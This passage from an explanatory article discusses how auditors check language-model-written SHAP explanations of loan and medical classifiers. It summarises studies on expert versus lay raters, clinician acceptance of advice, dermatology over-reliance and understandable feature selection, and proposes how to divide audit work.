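Despite these doubts, a SHAP narrative should still report the SHAP values in its prompt correctly. If the prompt contains a positive SHAP value and the text describes a negative effect, the text misreports SHAP, regardless of what the classifier did. The doubts matter most for ungrounded texts and self-explanations, which don't claim to report SHAP values.

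### Tests that don't depend on SHAP

Researchers could avoid the problem by writing the classifier's rules themselves, though none of the studies above did this. For example, they could simulate loan applicants, refuse everyone who has missed three payments and lives in certain postcodes, and then ask for explanations. They would know for certain whether the classifier used the postcode. They could also make the rules strange on purpose, to see whether the explanations describe the actual rules or replace them with more plausible ones.

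The logistic regression in Geng and colleagues' study came closest to a direct test, because its weights are known exactly and the comparison didn't use SHAP. The language models still guessed badly. But the ranking of features depended on a convention, because the researchers multiplied each weight by the feature's value, while SHAP would first subtract the feature's average from that value. Unless the features have been rescaled to average zero, the two methods can rank them differently.

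Even when we know a classifier's rules, we therefore can't settle every claim about what it did. We know everything about the classifier in the loan example, but the postcode's contribution is still 0.10 if it is added first, 0.16 if it is added last, and 0.13 on average across the possible orders. We can determine from the rules whether the classifier used a feature and what it would have done with a different value, but not whether the postcode was "a minor factor".

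A bank can test a definite claim in the text by running the classifier again with a different input value. To get a testable claim, the prompt could ask for a sentence stating what change would have reversed the decision. A program could check that sentence before the auditor saw it.

Another approach is to hold the prediction fixed and change something the classifier never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues kept an applicant's other details and SHAP values the same but changed the sex, age or race in the prompt, which stated that the classifier had not used these attributes. When the language models could see the attributes, they gave less explanation to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. Leaving the attributes out of the prompt removed most of this difference. The classifier had done the same thing each time, so it can't have caused the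 change in the text.

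## When does an audit need an expert in the domain?

An audit needs a domain expert when the auditor must judge whether the classifier's reason is a good one, not just identify it. A loan officer can learn from an accurate written explanation that a blood test raised a patient's predicted risk by 12 percentage points, but still can't judge whether the test should matter that much.

Auditors use three kinds of knowledge, and often no one person has all three. One is statistical knowledge, which lets them read SHAP values, such as the postcode's 0.13 in the loan example, without mistaking them for causes.

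Domain knowledge lets auditors judge whether the reason given for a decision is a good one. A lending expert, for example, knows how well missed payments predict default and whether the law lets the bank consider postcodes.

Knowledge of the particular model and data covers how the bank built its table and classifier, such as whether a payment that arrives a day late counts as missed, or whether the bank merged two customer databases last spring. Even an excellent statistician or lending expert might not know these things.

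### A loan applicant and a heart patient

A written explanation can replace some of the statistical knowledge an auditor needs. The SHAP narrative about the refused loan gives the units and the baseline, so readers don't need to know in advance that SHAP values start from an average. But its sentence about the postcode doesn't help them decide whether a bank may refuse someone because of where they live.

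*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports what cardiovascular healthcare professionals thought of SHAP charts. They had domain knowledge but lacked statistical knowledge, the opposite of most auditors. One admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels and units unclear. A brief explanation cleared this up, and a written one could presumably have done the same.

The clinicians then compared the chart with their own experience. One clinician would also have expected NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, to matter most. A loan officer given the same chart and brief explanation would learn that NT-proBNP ranked first, but would accept an absurd ranking just as readily.

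This kind of agreement is fairly weak evidence that the classifier is sound, since an ungrounded text would probably have mentioned NT-proBNP too. Domain knowledge is most useful when the chart contradicts it, because the expert then has a reason to look further. The clinicians also asked for normal ranges on the chart. These are domain knowledge too, but a text can easily include them, and anyone can look them up to check.

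A language model's explanation could often supply the medical or legal knowledge an auditor lacks, and a current model may well be right about lending law more often than the average auditor. But an auditor who can't judge the model's legal claim has only replaced trust in the classifier with trust in the language model. A bank might reasonably choose to do that, but it would no longer have a person checking the reason given for a decision.

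Neither statistics nor domain knowledge is enough when a column is obscure. *TLRD* includes a sample text about an applicant to the lender Home Credit, whom a language model expected to default. One of its reasons is that a column called FLAG_DOCUMENT_3 has the value 1, which is true of 77.8% of people who default and 70.4% of people who don't. About 8.1% of all applicants default, so a statistician can work out the risk for applicants with a 1 in that column:

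$$\frac{0.081 \times 0.778}{0.081 \times 0.778 + 0.919 \times 0.704} \approx 0.089$$

Having supplied document 3 raises an applicant's risk from 8.1% to 8.9%, so it is a weak reason on its own. A lending expert can't add much, because the feature's name doesn't show what the document is or why some applicants supplied it. The auditor has to ask someone who knows Home Credit's data.

### When AI experts and laypeople rate the same answers

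Even when SHAP values are put into words, an audit still needs someone with the statistical knowledge to notice when the words are wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) tested who notices these errors. They took 20 exchanges in which people had asked a chatbot about a loan decision or a diabetes prediction. The chatbot's original answers came from templates, and a GPT-4 model wrote new ones from the same information.

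Nine AI researchers and practitioners and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5, although not everyone rated every answer.

| | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
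| Factual correctness, answers about SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Factual correctness, answers about domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Experts and laypeople both found the language model's answers more useful and more plausible than the template's. The experts rated them as less factually correct, especially on SHAP values. Laypeople rated them as slightly more correct overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42), and they also rated them as less correct on SHAP values. These ratings don't establish that laypeople mistake fluent answers for accurate ones, but laypeople seemed to notice fewer problems than the experts, and they still preferred the language model's answers about SHAP values.

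Many of the errors about SHAP occurred because the language model misread the direction of the chart's axis. The researchers had flipped the axis to help lay readers, so that positive bars pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes went back to the usual reading and reversed a feature's effect.

The researchers hadn't chosen these AI experts for any knowledge of lending or diabetes. They also told everyone to ignore their personal knowledge and to mark any added information as incorrect, even if it was plausible. The study therefore tested how well people can compare a text with its source. Making that comparison takes statistical knowledge and patience, and the automatic checkers in the previous section can do much of the work.

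The last row of the table covers answers that rephrased a passage of medical or financial information from the prompt. Both groups rated these about as highly as the template's answers, so the language model seems to have passed on domain knowledge accurately when the prompt supplied it. A doctor or a lender would have to judge whether the passage itself was right.

The correctness ratings are noisy. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, hardly better than chance. Experts agreed somewhat more about SHAP values (0.30), where they also saw the largest gap. A technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some participants, so the researchers had to collect more ratings.

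### Doctors accept more advice with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) studied domain experts, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. The doctors accepted the advice more with the clinical explanation than in either other condition.

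The study measured acceptance as weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the system's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A surgeon who plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and orders three has moved halfway to the recommendation, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the clinical explanation as well. Among residents, who are still in training, the averages were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. There were few senior doctors, so their averages are rough, but they still seem to have responded to the explanation.

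Weight of advice measures how much doctors accept advice, not whether their decisions are accurate. The surgeon in the example has a weight of advice of 0.5 whether the patient needed four units or two. A higher weight is an improvement if the advice was right but a sign of over-reliance if it was wrong. The doctors also reported more trust and satisfaction with the clinical explanation, and both correlated with acceptance, but neither shows that they made better decisions.

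The study's abstract also leaves unclear whether doctors or a language model wrote the clinical explanations. If doctors wrote them, the explanations already reflected domain knowledge. A SHAP narrative that a language model wrote without a doctor's help might not be as persuasive or as sound.

### Skin photographs and a persuasive wrong answer

A larger experiment did measure accuracy and included both laypeople and doctors, but it used photographs of skin instead of tables. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

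Participants judged each of the 12 photographs with and without the help of an AI system that was right about ten of them. Some saw only the system's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the system's help.

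| Shown to laypeople | When the system was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

As in the worked example with 100 loan applications, the written explanations produced the largest overall gain in accuracy but also the largest loss when the system was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, the explanations would raise laypeople's overall accuracy only for systems that are right more than about 58% of the time, and they would make laypeople worse at catching errors however accurate the system was.

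One example shows why laypeople had trouble. The system mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's text supported this diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that invented features were rare in such texts. A more common error was applying a medical criterion to something that only partly met it. Laypeople can see that a mole is lopsided, but they need training to judge whether it is lopsided enough to suggest melanoma.

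Laypeople were also poor judges of the texts' quality. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the system was right, the text's advantage over heat maps and similar images was clearest among the explanations they rated as poor. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, and ungrounded texts about loans are often generic too.

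A second experiment tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing only the model's prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with accompanying text raised it by 17.7, but the difference wasn't significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

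That conclusion is probably too generous. Doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. If a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong and they follow bad advice to a different wrong diagnosis, their accuracy stays the same. The laypeople started at about 70% accuracy on a task with only two answers, so their score fell every time they gave up a correct answer because of the system's advice.

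A fairer comparison is between the doctors and 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the system was right. Significantly more students than doctors were deferential, and people with more expertise in skin disease were less likely to be. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. But the measure has a similar flaw, because someone who ignored the system and misdiagnosed the two or three cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. Some of the apparent deference may therefore be a lack of skill.

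The text did help doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without the AI system. That could help an auditor decide which cases to pass on to a colleague. But despite doctors' expertise, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the system's answer and the text before making their own diagnosis.

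Expertise may also help less with tables than with images. A doctor can compare the words "irregular border" with the photograph, but a row of loan data contains only the numbers that the classifier has already used. In the earlier experiments, SHAP values didn't reliably improve the decisions of professional fraud analysts, even though they knew the domain well.

### What raters can catch without domain knowledge

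Domain experts are expensive, so researchers often adapt their evaluations to the raters they have. In *TLRD*, computer scientists rated the texts for the four datasets in which the model chooses between categories, but not for the two in which it predicts the price of a house or a diamond. The paper also leaves those two out of its automatic checks of the texts, because the predicted numbers fluctuate too much.

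Regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, would also have required raters to know more about the domain. Most people have some idea whether a manager with a degree is likely to earn more than $50,000. But they would need to know the diamond trade to judge whether a diamond's features justify a price of $5,000 rather than $4,000.

Even the simpler tasks were partly beyond these annotators. One dataset was about whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. A computer scientist can judge whether an explanation of such a prediction is clear and well organised, but can't reliably judge whether its medical reasoning is sound. The training method adds to this concern, because a large language model was given the correct outcome for each row and wrote reasons why it was plausible, and smaller models learned from those reasons. *TLRD* acknowledges that some of the reasons may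 be plausible but unsupported, and that only a larger study with domain experts could fully assess how the explanations would affect real decisions.

In the audit of MARICL, two people with no expertise in the field flagged 80 of the 100 explanations with shuffled feature names. They didn't know which method had produced each item. Across all 230 items they rated, their average scores were within 0.3 points of the LLM judges' on every scale.

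The two raters' task was like noticing that a narrative attributes income's SHAP value to missed payments. If the names had been right and the chemistry wrong, they would have had nothing to check the text against. Rezaei and Krishnan acknowledge this limit, describing the ratings as measures of readability and perceived plausibility, and they call for expert review before anyone uses the system in a new field.

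The expertise a check requires depends on the subject. MARICL also wrote formulas for sorting animals into groups. Its formula for mammals gives points for hair and for milk, with a bonus for animals that have both and don't lay eggs, and almost any adult can check that. Its formula for making proteins in a test tube assumes that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, strengthen each other's effect. Only someone who knows biochemistry can judge whether that is likely.

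The biochemist might still not know where the formula stops working. Rezaei and Krishnan took formulas from one batch of experiments and applied them to others. The formulas improved the predictions in 95.3% of tests on batches with the same chemical protocol, but in only 2.7% of tests on batches with a different one. The chemistry in the explanation could be plausible in both cases. To catch the problem, an auditor would need to know something about the data, namely which protocol each row came from.

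### Choosing features that people understand

A company can reduce the need for expertise by building its classifier from features that its readers know. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried this with two tables, one for predicting which customers might leave a phone company and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. People rated how well they understood each feature, including how it was measured and how it related to the outcome. An algorithm picked the ten most informative features, and the classifier used the five that people understood best.

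The team tested the resulting explanations in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, comparing a classifier built in roughly this way with one that used the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them. For smoking, the more understandable set had age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and a measure of kidney function. A template turned each classifier's SHAP values into sentences. In September 2026, 126 people took part in the evaluation.

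When people compared two explanations, they said they better understood the one with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons about phone customers and 200 of 300 about smoking. The researchers estimate these preferences at 64.5% and 71.6% after allowing for differences between participants. But when other participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither was significant. Some participants rated everything higher than others did, which accounted for more than half of the remaining variation and would have made a small difference hard to detect.

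Choosing more understandable features had almost no effect on accuracy. For smoking, balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on smokers and non-smokers, was 75.5% with the understandable features and 75.4% with the most informative ones. Limiting the classifier to five features reduced accuracy more. In the same study, a classifier with all 24 medical features reached 83.1% without any tuning.

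A list of only five features may be worth some of that loss to an auditor, because a narrative can easily cover all of them. Replacing obscure features in the classifier is also more honest than hiding them in the explanation, which then still describes the classifier that made the decision.

However, the study asked people which explanation they felt they understood, and didn't test whether they understood it. People can also know what a word means without knowing whether it is a good reason. Everyone knows what a postcode is, so it would probably score well on the researchers' scale, yet it is the feature in the loan example that most needs an expert's judgement. Both smoking classifiers used height, which readers understand, but they may not realise that it could partly be a proxy for sex.

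Familiar words can be confusing too. In the earlier study, people found "hearing (left)" harder to understand than any other feature in the medical table, including the enzymes. The researchers suspect that people didn't know the measurement scale. A bank could easily fix that kind of problem by adding units and a short definition to every feature in the text.

### Dividing the work

Non-experts can find some serious errors just by reading carefully. In the earlier study, one of Rossberg and colleagues' sample explanations gives a phone customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset records tenure in months, so this would be more than 500 years. Samples from the two studies also contradict each other. One in the earlier study describes monthly charges of 165.83 as below average, while one in the later study, based on the same table, describes charges of 96.05 as above average.

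An employer could divide the questions in an audit like this:

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text match the row and the SHAP values? | A careful non-expert or a program | The row and the SHAP values |
| Does the text leave out a feature that mattered? | A careful non-expert or a program | The full list of SHAP values |
| Would a different value have changed the decision? | Anyone who can run the classifier | Access to the classifier |
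| What does this column mean, and is the entry correct? | Someone who knows the data | Definitions and original documents |
| Is this a sound and lawful reason? | A domain expert, sometimes with a lawyer | The reason and the relevant rules |
| Was the decision right? | A domain expert, and not always then | Evidence from outside the table |

Non-experts can refer a case to an expert when it has a reason that surprises them, a feature that might stand in for ethnicity or sex, or a prediction close to the threshold. But they will miss unsound reasons that look ordinary, so an expert should also review a random sample of the cases they have cleared. If 5% of those cases contain an unsound reason that the expert would recognise, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

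The expert should look at the applicant's file and form an opinion before reading the written explanation, given how the doctors responded when they saw the system's answer first.
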